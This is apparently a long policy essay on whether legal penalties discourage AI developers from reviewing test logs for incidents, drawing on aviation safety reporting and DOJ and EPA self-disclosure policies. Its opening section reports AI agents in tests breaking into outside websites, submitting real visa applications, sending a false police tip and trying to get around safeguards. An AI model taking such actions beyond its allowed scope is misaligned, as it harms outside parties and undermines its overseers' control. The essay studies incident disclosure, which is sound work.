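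The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, so Anthropic could have left its logs unread, quite possibly without anyone finding out. The speed of the review also suggests that expense does not stop developers from reading old logs, at least once they know what to search for. A smaller review would have been much less informative, since reading a random tenth of those runs would have carried a 53% chance of missing all six.

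OpenAI's disclosure evidently prompted a search at a competitor rather than discouraging one, perhaps partly because it made ignorance harder to defend. Before 21 July, a developer could say that it had no particular reason to suspect its test environments. After that date, it would be obvious to a court that a reasonable company would have checked them.

Anthropic also had something to gain from disclosing the incidents itself, because a company that waits for someone else to reveal an incident loses the chance to explain it first. It praised OpenAI for publishing, but listed several ways its own incidents differed and argued that they were closer to an operational failure than to a failure to align its models with human intentions. But Anthropic also wrote that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, an admission that a plaintiff's lawyer could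 quote to a jury.

The number of known incidents grew quickly in September. OpenAI and outside researchers disclosed incidents including a leak of 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users and a breach of an Australian government website. On 26 September, Mills (2026) reported in Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of events in which models had done something that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The events included both failed and successful attempts to get around safeguards, and most were not known to have caused harm outside the companies. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's review had not gone as fast as it would have liked.

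A total like this is weak evidence of which developer is dangerous. Mills's sources pointed out that companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so a small rate of misbehavior produces a large number of events. Some of the tests also resembled red-teaming. A developer that tests twice as much should find roughly twice as many events, even if its model is no worse. Zuckerberg made a similar complaint about abuse reports in 2021.

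Two days later, on 28 September, Florida's attorney general asked for a temporary injunction against OpenAI, alleging inadequate safety measures and citing the Axios report. The next day a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The Florida request is the closest example in the AI record to what the critics predicted. Companies had been examining their models' misconduct, some of it provoked on purpose, and a state used news of that work against one of them.

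On 30 September the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the July incident, according to another Axios report, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026). A developer that had stayed silent might therefore have been investigated anyway.

Disclosure may still have influenced what the FTC asked for. Axios's Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop* that on 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each, covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. A developer that has investigated an incident has far more to hand over than one that has not. Also on 14 October, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users about the safety of its chatbot.

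Anthropic had meanwhile disclosed more incidents of its own. In May and August, a model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a real State Department website. In July, another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The company's July review covered only cybersecurity tests, which may be why it missed the May visa applications. Hoefer (2026) says in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that Anthropic itself reported the applications to the government and that the department processed none of them.

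Officials responded with criticism. The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that developers must notify the government of incidents immediately and repair any harm. Curi reports that the administration called the use of government systems "fraudulent". Philadelphia's police criticized a delay of roughly two months, because Anthropic didn't detect the tip until late September and told them in early October. If Anthropic hadn't investigated, the police might still not know that a model had sent the tip.

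Requiring immediate notification cannot by itself shorten most of that delay, because a company can't report an incident until it finds it. A developer that searches its old logs and finds incidents then has to explain why it is reporting them late. But none of the official actions that autumn punished a developer for giving a regulator a false or incomplete account. Florida complained about inadequate safeguards, the state attorneys general complained about misleading users, and the FTC was looking into possible harm to consumers. If OpenAI or Anthropic were tempted to stop reading logs in October, candor penalties were probably a small part of the reason.

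Disclosures continued at least into mid-November. On 13 November the research group Epoch AI and the evaluation company Trajectory Labs each published an account of an incident in which AI agents that Trajectory was testing had tried to break into Epoch's website. No regulator required either report, according to Neely's blog post *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (2026). Trajectory described its mistakes in detail, including a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave.

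Neely thinks each organization was candid partly because it knew the other would publish. Neither had much choice about whether the incident would come out, and both had reputations for openness to protect. A large AI developer whose model deceives only its own staff has no other party waiting to publish.

### What a chill would look like

The pressures that changed Meta could still change AI developers. Meta's lawyers had years to respond to the leaks, and the largest penalties came five years after them. AI companies had faced lawsuits and subpoenas over these incidents for only about six weeks when Epoch and Trajectory published. The companies had also started most of their reviews before the lawsuits, and a developer can't easily stop a log review it has publicly announced. Canceling the next review would be easier because nobody has announced it.

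OpenAI and Anthropic had another reason to keep disclosing risks, because both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Olson expected legal liability to feature prominently among the risks they describe to investors. A company about to go public may prefer revealing bad news before the sale, when it can still adjust the price, to being sued over it by shareholders afterward. That reason will weaken after the sale, although public companies also have disclosure duties.

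The number of disclosures can also rise while developers look less carefully. Suppose that 20 in every 100,000 test runs contain an incident, and that a review finds every incident in the runs it covers.

| | Before the lawsuits | After the lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 1 million | 4 million |
| Share of runs reviewed | 50% | 25% |
| Incidents found and disclosed | 100 | 200 |
| Incidents nobody found | 100 | 600 |

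This developer now reviews half as large a share of its runs as before, and its undiscovered incidents have increased sixfold, yet its disclosures alone would suggest that it had become more open. The most useful figure to collect would therefore be the monthly share of runs that each developer reviews, along with what it counts as a review. Anthropic's published figure of 141,006 runs is a good start, but it covers only one type of test during one search.

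A falling share would not prove that the law was the cause, since testing might have grown faster than the staff. A better test would compare kinds of investigation that grew equally fast but carry different legal risks. If a developer kept reading logs that help it train better models but cut back on reconstructing what its agents had done to outsiders, fear of legal consequences would be a more likely explanation than a shortage of staff. Researchers could also check whether the change followed an event such as Florida's court filing or the start of New York's rules in January 2027.

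It would also be useful to track who finds incidents first, because outsiders should discover a larger share of the incidents that affect them when a developer looks less. Independent researchers did so with OpenAI's agents on RubyGems. The delay between an incident and its discovery might also lengthen. It was about three months for the earliest of Anthropic's intrusions and about two months for the false police tip. Neither measure helps much with misconduct that stays inside a company, and the delay can be calculated only for incidents that someone eventually finds. An auditor could partly solve this by planting records of fictional break-ins in the logs and counting how many the developer's reviewers notice.

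None of these figures would show a study that a company considered and rejected. To find such studies, researchers would need the proposals that managers turned down and the changes that lawyers requested, which are the records that have revealed the most about Meta. They might also need to see how reports have changed, since GM's engineers could follow their list of forbidden words without running fewer tests. Companies rarely volunteer such records. Zuckerberg wrote his email about research in September 2021, and the public first read it in early 2026, after a state sued and a court unsealed it.

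## What non-punitive reporting achieved in aviation

US aviation regulators have tried for more than fifty years to get people to volunteer the kind of damaging information that came out at Meta only through leaks and lawsuits. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes safety rules and punishes people who break them, but it also runs or sponsors several programs that protect people who report problems. These programs have produced a very large number of reports, but it is much less clear whether they have made anyone look harder for problems.

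| Program | Who supplies the information | Who receives it | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) | Any individual | NASA | The FAA can't use the report, and it waives the penalty for many inadvertent violations |
| Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) | Employees of a participating company | A committee of the company, the union and the FAA | The FAA sends a warning or a letter of correction at most |
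| Flight-data monitoring | Recorders on an airline's planes | The airline | The FAA doesn't use the data for enforcement |
| Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program (VDRP) | Companies | The FAA | No civil penalty |

### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 hit a mountain in northern Virginia on its way to land near Washington, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. Similarly, when an AI developer fixes a safety problem without disclosing it, other developers may not learn of the risk.

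The FAA started a reporting program in April 1975, but pilots' organizations opposed it. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, traces their distrust partly to an earlier FAA study of near collisions. People who had supplied information for that study believed the agency had manipulated or omitted the data. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which can't fine pilots or suspend their licenses, to receive and analyze the reports.

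Anyone can file a report, including pilots, controllers and mechanics. The form has a detachable strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA's staff first check for reports of crimes and accidents, which they pass to the authorities with the names attached. For other reports, an analyst may call the reporter with questions. NASA then stamps the strip, returns it as proof of filing and keeps no copy. It also deletes any other details that could identify the people involved. If the report describes an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA after removing those details.

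Federal rules prohibit the FAA from using the reports for enforcement, except when they concern crimes or accidents. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the system's confidentiality has never failed under NASA's management.

The FAA may still learn about the event from someone else, such as a controller who watched the plane enter the wrong airspace. The pilot can then use the stamped strip to avoid a fine or suspension, if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The pilot must also have had no other violation on record in the previous five years, and must have filed within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it. The words "should have known" prevent a pilot from delaying the deadline by choosing not to check. California's AI law, by contrast, starts its reporting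 deadline when the developer discovers an incident.

Even if it waives the penalty, the FAA can still investigate and formally find that the pilot broke a rule, and that finding makes the pilot ineligible for another waiver for five years. The requirement that a violation be "inadvertent" also excludes some conduct that wasn't deliberate. Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction* describes a case in which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which hears pilots' appeals, upheld a finding that a pilot's conduct was neither deliberate nor inadvertent.

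CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, an essay by a pilot, describes the kind of event that non-punitive reporting handles well. Another radio call drowned out part of a controller's instruction to stay clear of busy airspace, so the pilot thought the controller had given permission to enter and flew through a corner of it. Nobody got hurt, so there was no accident to investigate, but the same misunderstanding could have caused a collision.

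### Airline employees and the review committee

ASAP lets employees report their own mistakes to their employer and the FAA together. An airline joins by signing an agreement with the FAA and the relevant union. A pilot normally has to report within 24 hours. A committee of representatives from the airline, the union and the FAA decides whether to accept the report, and may recommend retraining the pilot or changing a procedure. The committee works by consensus, but if its members can't agree about an apparent violation, the FAA's representative decides.

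If the report is the only evidence of what happened, the FAA takes no action. If the FAA has other evidence, it sends a warning notice or a letter of correction. The airline cannot use the report to discipline the employee, but it can require more training. The program excludes anyone who intentionally disregarded safety, which can include lying about an inspection. The FAA gives the example of a first officer who claimed to have finished an inspection without checking the top of the wing for ice.

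The Transportation Department's inspector general began to examine ASAP after a contract mechanic died in El Paso in January 2006. He was looking for an oil leak while two pilots ran the engine. The pilots filed an ASAP report within a day, and the committee accepted it. DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits* (2009) criticizes that decision and notes that the FAA's representative had once flown for the same airline. ASAP protected employees but not the company, so the pilots received warning letters, while an FAA investigation recommended a $55,000 penalty against the airline.

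The auditors argued that the program should exclude accidents because the government investigates those anyway. The FAA replied that pilots might be more candid in an ASAP report than in an interview with a federal investigator. The auditors disagreed, saying that aviation professionals would understand their responsibility to be candid with investigators. Critics and defenders of harsh candor penalties disagree about companies in much the same way.

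Many people in the industry saw ASAP as an amnesty. In FAA surveys, half of respondents reported that perception in 2005, 16% in 2006 and 25% in 2007, although the 2006 survey had only 12 participants. Some pilots objected even to extra training after a report because they considered it punishment.

The most serious disputes were between pilots and airlines. ASAP lapsed for American Airlines pilots in 2008, after the airline and the union could not agree whether American could discipline a pilot for a reported event it had also learned about independently. Pilots at Comair and US Airways left the program in similar disputes. Delta's pilots stayed out from December 2006 until January 2009, partly because Delta made pilots who had filed reports take extra test flights.

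Leniency from the FAA could not prevent these lapses, because the pilots mainly feared their employers. An AI developer might likewise ignore a regulator's promise of leniency if its main concern is lawsuits. The lapse at American is weaker evidence about how much safety information disappeared, because the audit doesn't count the lost reports and American's pilots could still write to NASA.

### Reading flight data

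ASRS and ASAP depend on someone deciding to report, while flight-data monitoring, which the FAA calls Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), uses data that planes record on every flight. An airline collects the data after routine flights and searches it with software for events such as an unusually steep descent. If many crews approach one airport too fast, the airline can change its training or ask the FAA to change the approach. Of the four programs, FOQA is the most similar to an AI developer reading its agents' logs.

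An airline that monitors its flights will inevitably find some violations. Under a federal rule issued in 2001, the FAA does not use data from an approved monitoring program to punish the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. This removes one reason for airlines to avoid monitoring. To get the protection, an airline must still have an approved plan for correcting the problems it finds, and it must give the FAA aggregate data.

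The restriction also makes the FAA less effective. DOT Office of Inspector General (2013) found that the agency did not let its inspectors use confidential flight data or ASAP reports to oversee airlines. FAA officials said they had never intended the data for that purpose. But an inspector who can't see that an airline's crews keep approaching too fast may inspect something else instead. An AI regulator could avoid this problem by using the findings of a developer's log reviews to decide what to inspect, while promising not to punish the developer for them.

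Even data without such a restriction can be hard to obtain. AirlineGeeks' *Watchdog Faults FAA's Oversight of United's Maintenance Practices* reports that FAA inspectors struggled to get information from United's safety-management system, partly because the airline was reluctant to share it and partly because inspectors did not know enough about how to access it.

### When the company reports itself

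VDRP is the best comparison for an AI developer because a company uses it to report its own violation to the agency that could fine it. ASRS and ASAP mainly protect individuals, who worry about their licenses and jobs. Under an AI law that fines companies, executives and lawyers would decide whether to look for safety risks and what to disclose. VDRP also covers companies that build aircraft, not just those that fly them.

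The company must notify the FAA immediately after detecting the violation, generally before the agency learns about it from someone else. The violation must have been inadvertent, must not cast doubt on the company's qualifications, and must stop at once. The company must also develop a lasting "comprehensive fix", in the FAA's term, and later audit itself to check that the fix worked.

Under the procedure in effect in 2014, an airline had 24 hours to give its first notice and normally ten working days to send a written report. An FAA inspector and a senior manager both had to accept the disclosure. The airline then made the repair while the FAA monitored it, and the same two officials decided whether to close the case. If they closed it, the airline received a letter instead of a fine. The FAA says it keeps the letter on record for one year and discards it if the violation doesn't recur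 in that time.

This is a complete discount on the civil penalty, which is more generous than Arlen and Kraakman recommend. But the discount isn't certain. AviationPros' *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure* warns that the FAA can reject a disclosure by questioning a company's qualifications, and can then shut the company down. That risk is greatest for companies with the worst problems, whose disclosures are probably the most useful.

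DOT Office of Inspector General's *Further Actions Are Needed to Improve FAA's Oversight* (2014) reports that 98% of major airlines had participated in the program since 2008. Ten airlines in its sample made 1,335 disclosures in a little under five years, or about one per airline every two weeks. The sample favored airlines that disclosed often, so the industry average was probably lower.

The airlines usually found these violations through internal audits, quality checks, data analysis and their employees' ASAP reports. Protecting a mechanic who admits skipping a step can therefore lead the company to disclose the violation. Officials at seven of the ten airlines told the auditors that their local FAA office strongly encouraged them to file a company disclosure for incidents reported through ASAP.

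Airlines already had to look for their own violations, with or without the waiver. Federal rules require them to monitor how well their maintenance programs work, and the FAA can order particular inspections. VDRP mostly affects what an airline does after it finds a violation. A similar waiver might do less to encourage an AI developer in California to search for violations, since the developer has no general duty to read its logs.

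### Southwest's overdue inspections

Southwest Airlines abused the program by disclosing that it had failed to look for cracks. In 1988, part of the hull had torn off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet, killing one person. The FAA later ordered airlines to inspect the hulls of older 737s every 4,500 flights once a plane had made 35,000. This duty to investigate had a clear schedule, which makes it easier to enforce than the EU AI Act's duty to conduct adversarial testing.

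Southwest said it discovered on 14 March 2007 that it had missed these inspections on 46 planes. It told the FAA's principal maintenance inspector the next day. FAA rules required the airline to ground the planes, but the inspector didn't make it do so. He encouraged Southwest to use VDRP, and the FAA accepted the disclosure on 19 March.

Southwest said it was now complying with the order, which would have meant inspecting or grounding every affected plane. But the planes made 1,451 flights in the eight days after the first notice, carrying about 145,000 passengers. When Southwest inspected them, it found cracks in five. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008) estimates that planes with overdue inspections had carried six million passengers over a period of up to nine months.

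The program did some of what its designers wanted. The FAA had not reviewed Southwest's system for following such orders since 1999, and the airline found the missed inspections itself and reported them within a day. But the FAA then let Southwest ignore the condition that the violation stop at once. Waiving a fine did not reduce the cost of taking 46 planes out of service, which may have concerned the airline more. Once the FAA had accepted the disclosure, Southwest also had little reason to fear a penalty for continuing.

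Two FAA inspectors and some Southwest officials said the principal inspector knew that the planes were still flying. The inspector had a close relationship with the airline. Southwest's manager for regulatory compliance had worked under him at the FAA and joined the airline only two weeks after leaving. The inspector could also accept and close Southwest's disclosures without a manager's approval or a check by anyone else at the FAA.

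Southwest also kept making similar disclosures. It violated four safety orders eight times between December 2006 and mid-2008, and the FAA repeatedly accepted solutions that didn't work. One of the two whistleblowers had raised concerns about the airline's compliance as early as 2003. After an unsubstantiated anonymous complaint against him, FAA managers took him off oversight duties for five months. The principal inspector, who admitted letting the flights continue, moved to another FAA office.

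The FAA eventually proposed to fine Southwest more than $10 million, so disclosing the violation did not guarantee protection. However, the agency did not begin enforcement until November 2007, seven months after its internal review found the inspector complicit. Defenders of harsh penalties can fairly object that the program protected misconduct for months, but the case is weaker evidence against offering waivers at all, because the FAA had missed the violation and might not have learned about it without Southwest's report.

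### Repairs that the FAA didn't check

After the Southwest case, the FAA required a senior manager to approve each disclosure and each decision to close a case. This addressed the risk of a single compromised inspector, but not the agency's habit of accepting promises without checking them. The 2014 audit examined 110 randomly selected disclosures. For 77 of them, the FAA's records had no details of any follow-up inspection. Inspectors said they had entered the results in other databases, but those entries were often too vague to match to a disclosure.

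Some airlines did not check their repairs either. Three of the ten never carried out the self-audits the program required. One airline disclosed that it had failed to inspect an airplane battery and promised to upgrade its maintenance software. It never completed the upgrade and later missed another inspection. The FAA's inspectors didn't know the upgrade was unfinished, even though the airline had filed a second disclosure about a similar violation.

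Airlines did not have to state the underlying cause of a violation, so inspectors often had to rely on memory to connect disclosures. Frequent staff changes made repeated violations hard to notice. One new inspector accepted three disclosures from a major airline about flights with too few flight attendants before realizing that the FAA had already accepted nine others.

The program works better when an airline identifies the cause. In one case from the audit, an airline discovered that a plane had flown four times with a battery past its shelf life. The airline traced the error to its parts-tracking system, corrected the system, and had reported no further cases by the time of the audit.

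ASAP had similar weaknesses. At one airline, employees filed 310 reports in three months, which led to three safety improvements. The FAA didn't learn what the other reports were about, so it couldn't tell whether other airlines had the same problems. Airlines kept the reports on their own computers and treated them as so confidential that the inspector general's auditors couldn't examine them. The separate program for air traffic controllers also collected more information than the FAA used effectively, according to Claims Journal's *Federal Air Safety Program Falling Short* (2012).

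The FAA still has trouble spotting repeat violations by airlines. AIN's *Watchdog Cites Safety, ATC Updates Top FAA Challenges* (2026) quotes the inspector general's warning that inspectors who don't consistently analyze past violations miss chances to address what caused them. AVweb's *FAA Admits Lax Oversight Of Southwest Airlines* describes another "cozy" relationship between Southwest and senior FAA officials from 2018 to 2020.

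### What happened when protection changed

The best test of whether protection increases reporting is what happens when a regulator grants or withdraws it. In 1968, the FAA granted protection from punishment for near midair collisions. The FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969) explains that many people had not reported these events because they feared punishment. Under the new policy, one report protected everybody involved, even if it revealed a violation. The FAA planned a one-year study and then extended the policy until the end of 1971.

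Eisenbraun says that reports "fell dramatically" after the FAA withdrew immunity, and that the agency then abandoned the program because it received too few reports to be useful. But he gives no figures and relies on testimony from a 1979 congressional hearing where several witnesses defended immunity. He also dates the withdrawal to about a year after the program began, which conflicts with the FAA's extension. The decline is plausible, but this evidence is too weak to estimate how much immunity affects reporting.

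That hearing was about an attempt to weaken ASRS. In the program's first years, one report to NASA protected everyone involved in an event, much as the near-collision policy had. Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, wanted to end this waiver. He said it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the FAA had completed 324. A congressman replied that more than a quarter of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA in time whether anyone had filed a report.

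A compromise in 1979 limited the waiver of penalties to people who had filed a report themselves and whom the FAA had not found in violation since the program began in 1975. The FAA later shortened that period to five years. The promise of confidentiality remained. Supporters of the old system had feared that reports would decline, but *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* describes a later increase from about 3,000 reports a year to 32,000. A limited waiver and strong confidentiality were evidently enough to keep people reporting.

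The increase doesn't mean that the narrower waiver was just as good. As Eisenbraun pointed out, two pilots who made the same mistake would now each have to file a report to protect themselves. That could raise the number of reports without NASA learning of any more events. People with a recent violation also lost much of their legal incentive to report, and theirs may be the mistakes NASA most needs to hear about.

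In 1997, a freedom-of-information law forced Denmark's aviation regulator to reveal the contents of incident reports. In 1998, the regulator received half as many reports as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of its directors. The law made reports public rather than adding fines, although publication could also expose people to prosecution. A similar fear of publicity seems to have influenced Meta after the 2021 leaks.

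By 2000, controllers and pilots were not reporting some cases in which planes came too close together, because they feared punishment. Denmark's parliament responded in 2001 with a law that made reporting compulsory but barred prosecutors from using a report against the person who filed it. According to *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, the law also promises confidentiality and punishes anyone who breaches it.

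Reports about flight operations then rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). The regulator received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002, and an average of about 3,700 a year over the first five years. About a quarter of the 2002 reports concerned air traffic control, many of them about types of events that people hadn't reported before.

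These figures are encouraging, but Denmark introduced the duty, the immunity and the confidentiality at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. If the regulator measured the increase from a year after the 1998 decline, some of it would also have been a recovery from the earlier loss of confidentiality. A rise of 75% would then bring flight reports only to about seven eighths of their 1996 level.

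### More reports, more searching and fewer accidents

NASA received about 400 reports a month when ASRS began. In 2023 it received 106,087, or about 8,841 a month, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The ASRS newsletter, *CALLBACK*, now puts the monthly figure above 10,000 and the total since the program began above 2.3 million. People clearly trust the system enough to use it, but flying has also increased, online forms have made filing easier, and airlines can forward copies of employees' internal reports to NASA.

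More reporting doesn't necessarily mean more investigation. A pilot who enters the wrong airspace usually learns of it from a controller and only needs to write down what happened. NASA doesn't investigate the event afterward. Its *ASRS Database Online* states that NASA does not verify the reports and passes information to authorities who can investigate. An AI developer with unread logs has to do much more work before it has anything to disclose. A waiver that persuades a pilot to spend half an hour on a form might not persuade a company to spend a million dollars searching its logs.

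Reports can still lead to safety fixes. Controllers at Las Vegas directed two pilots to fly at 3,500 feet where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. NASA noticed that the pilots' reports were similar and told the FAA, which changed its procedures. Neither pilot crashed, so an accident investigation would not have found the problem. In 2023, NASA was on course to issue about 243 such alerts, according to General Aviation News' *More than 100,000 NASA reports expected to be filed in 2023* (2023). That is roughly one for every 440 reports, although NASA uses the rest to study longer-term patterns.

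A drop in the number of reports is just as hard to interpret. The *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) from ACSF, a safety foundation for charter operators, shows monthly ASAP reports falling from 210 in January to 146 in June, and reported violations falling from six to zero. ACSF suggests that safety may have improved, winter weather may have raised the earlier figures, or fewer employees may have taken part.

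Denmark's figures for runway incursions, in which a plane enters a runway without permission, have a similar problem. In private aviation, the regulator counted 23 in 2002, when it began a safety campaign, and 52 the next year. The count then fell to 31 in 2004, 18 in 2005 and 9 in 2006. The 2003 increase may have come from pilots recognizing and reporting more incursions. The later decrease is more likely to reflect real improvement, since total reports of all kinds seem to have stayed fairly steady. But most of the problem was at one airport with a complicated layout, and the numbers are small.

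None of this shows how many accidents non-punitive reporting has prevented. Flying has become much safer since 1974, but airlines have also gained better engines, simulators and collision-avoidance equipment. After the TWA crash, the FAA required airliners to carry devices that warn pilots when they are about to hit the ground. The crash also inspired the reporting system, which addresses the same danger, so it is very difficult to separate their effects.

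Aviation has also never relied on voluntary reporting alone. FAA's *ENR 1.14 Air Traffic Incidents* sets out the accident and incident reports that aircraft operators must file with the NTSB, which investigates accidents whether or not anyone volunteers information. Reporting to ASRS does not excuse anyone from filing reports that other rules require. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, give one reason to keep the systems separate, which they extend to AI: the threat of fines can discourage the reports that a learning system needs.

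Pilots decide whether to report an incident knowing that controllers, radar and flight recorders may reveal it anyway. That risk makes a waiver of penalties valuable to them. An AI developer has less to gain from a waiver if the only evidence is in logs that it controls and nobody has read.

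## Whether credit for self-disclosure makes companies look harder

Federal prosecutors offer companies a larger reward for reporting themselves than the FAA does, since a company that tells the US Justice Department about its own crime can often avoid prosecution. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is less generous, but since 1995 it has reduced penalties more for companies that find a violation through systematic checks than for those that find one by chance. Environmental law is therefore a better test of whether leniency makes companies search harder or only makes them more willing to report what they already know.

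### What prosecutors offer

The Department of Justice's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*, as revised in May 2025, has three tiers.

In the first tier, prosecutors decline to bring charges. To qualify, a company must disclose the misconduct voluntarily, cooperate fully and fix the problem promptly. The case must also have no aggravating circumstances, such as severe harm or a criminal case over similar misconduct in the previous five years. The company still has to give up its profits from the crime and compensate the victims. An earlier version of the policy from the Department of Justice offered only a presumption that prosecutors would decline.

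The second tier is for companies that cooperate and fix the problem but fall just short of the first tier. They may have reported in good faith but too late to count as voluntary, or their case may involve aggravating circumstances. Such a company normally signs a non-prosecution agreement, which spares it charges as long as it keeps certain promises. The agreement lasts less than three years and doesn't require an outside monitor. The fine is 75% below the bottom of the range in the federal sentencing guidelines. In the third tier, which covers everyone else, prosecutors decide the outcome and can reduce the fine by at most 50%.

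In March 2026 the Department of Justice replaced this policy, and those of its other offices, with a single policy for all corporate crime except antitrust offenses. The new policy keeps the three tiers, but the second-tier discount now ranges from 50% to 75%, according to the department's *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies*.

Suppose a company made $10 million through bribery and has to surrender that money in every case, and that the guidelines recommend a fine of $40 million to $80 million.

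| Outcome | Fine, $ millions | Fine plus surrendered profit |
|---|---|---|
| First tier | 0 | 10 |
| Second tier, 2025 policy | 10 | 20 |
| Second tier, 2026 policy | 10 to 20 | 20 to 30 |
| Third tier, with the largest discount in the 2025 policy | 20 | 30 |
| No discount, top of the range | 80 | 90 |

A company that hides the bribery, gets caught and then cooperates fully might pay only $30 million. Confessing for $10 million is therefore cheaper only if the company thinks its chance of getting caught is more than one in three. If it expects the second tier's 75% discount, that chance has to exceed two in three. At a 50% discount, it saves no money by coming forward, although it may get milder terms in other ways. Giving credit for cooperation after a company is caught weakens the incentive to come forward early. Without that credit, silence could cost $90 million, and a one-in-nine chance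 of getting caught would be enough to make a first-tier confession worthwhile.

A disclosure counts as voluntary only if the Department didn't already know about the misconduct, the company had no existing duty to tell the Department, and no leak or government investigation was imminent. The company must also disclose within a "reasonably prompt" time after learning of the misconduct, and it must prove that it did. The 2025 policy sets a fixed deadline only when a whistleblower reports to both the company and the Department. The company then has 120 days from the internal report to disclose, and it can still qualify for the first tier even if the whistleblower reached the Department first. The 2026 policy also accepts some disclosures that a company made first to another regulator, according to the National Law Review.

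If an AI regulator copied the condition about existing duties, it could give credit only for reports that developers weren't already required to make. That would leave little to reward, because California's law already requires developers to report certain incidents to the state. The regulator would have to give credit for prompt and complete reporting instead.

The Department encourages a company to disclose misconduct before it finishes an internal investigation, "if it chooses to conduct one", so a company can earn credit by reporting what it already knows. The policy requires some searching afterward, because the company has to analyze the causes of the misconduct and run an effective compliance program, which may include assessing its risks and testing its controls. But a company that never becomes aware of a crime has nothing to disclose, and the policy gives it no credit for having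 looked.

### What the number of declinations leaves out

The Department publishes its decisions not to prosecute under the policy. LexBlog reports that several companies obtained such decisions under the 2025 revision, including an insurance company whose foreign subsidiary allegedly bribed officials at state-owned banks in India. The first decision under the 2026 policy came nine days after the policy itself. According to *DOJ Issues First Resolution Under Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026), prosecutors declined to charge the French medical device company Balt SAS with foreign bribery and at the same time announced an indictment of two individuals.

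These cases are good evidence that prosecutors give the credit they promise, but poor evidence about whether companies search for misconduct. A complete count of disclosures would not be much better. If 40 companies have hidden bribery, the Department hears from ten whether all 40 investigate and a quarter of them report it, or only ten investigate and all of them report it. The count could even rise while fewer companies investigate, because whistleblowers can force a company to disclose misconduct it never looked for.

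Declinations also undercount disclosures, because some companies that come forward end up in a lower tier or turn out to have committed no crime. Neither figure includes companies that investigated, dismissed the people responsible and told nobody. Measuring whether the policy makes companies look harder would require counting internal investigations, including those that companies resolved without disclosing.

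### The EPA's extra credit for systematic auditing

Searching for environmental violations can take a lot of work. Occidental Petroleum had to check 140,000 points for leaks at its Texas plants, which produced between four and seven million data points to organize and analyze. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) use this example in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* to explain why regulators need companies to audit themselves. They also explain why companies hesitate. In several well-known cases before 1995, including one involving Coors in Colorado, a company discovered that a practice it had thought harmless was causing illegal emissions, told the regulators and received a significant fine.

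Some states responded with the audit privileges that Arlen and Kraakman criticized, or with immunity for violations that companies reported. The EPA thought these laws went much too far. It instead issued its Audit Policy in 1995 and revised it in 2000.

The Audit Policy divides a fine into two parts. One part recovers what the company gained by breaking the rule, such as the money it saved by not buying a filter, and the EPA still collects this in full. The other, called the gravity component, is the punishment. The EPA waives all of the gravity component if the company found the violation through a systematic auditing program, and 75% if the company found it another way. In both cases the company must disclose the violation within 21 days of discovering it, before the government or a private plaintiff prompts it to. It must also correct the violation within 60 days, take steps to prevent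 another and cooperate with the agency. Repeated violations and those that caused or may cause serious harm don't qualify.

For a violation with a gravity component of $100,000, a company that discloses saves $100,000 if it has an auditing program and $75,000 if it found the problem by luck. The extra $25,000 is the policy's only direct reward for looking systematically. It would cover very little of the cost of checking 140,000 points for leaks, although an auditing program may find many violations and can prevent others.

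*Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?* (Stafford, 2005) models how a company's decision to audit depends on the chance of an inspection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a factory has a 50% chance of unknowingly breaking a hazardous-waste rule. An audit costs $30,000. A violation costs the factory $1 million if an inspector finds it and $100,000 if the factory discloses it, including the cost of correcting it.

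| Chance of inspection | Hiding a known violation | Disclosing a known violation | Not auditing | Auditing, then disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| 15% | $150,000 | $100,000 | $75,000 | $80,000 |
| 5% | $50,000 | $100,000 | $25,000 | $80,000 |

With a 20% chance of inspection, the factory audits and discloses what it finds. At 5%, it does neither. At 15%, it would disclose a violation it already knew about, but it won't pay for an audit to look for one. The regulator could get it to audit by cutting the cost of disclosure from $100,000 to less than $90,000, or by inspecting more often.

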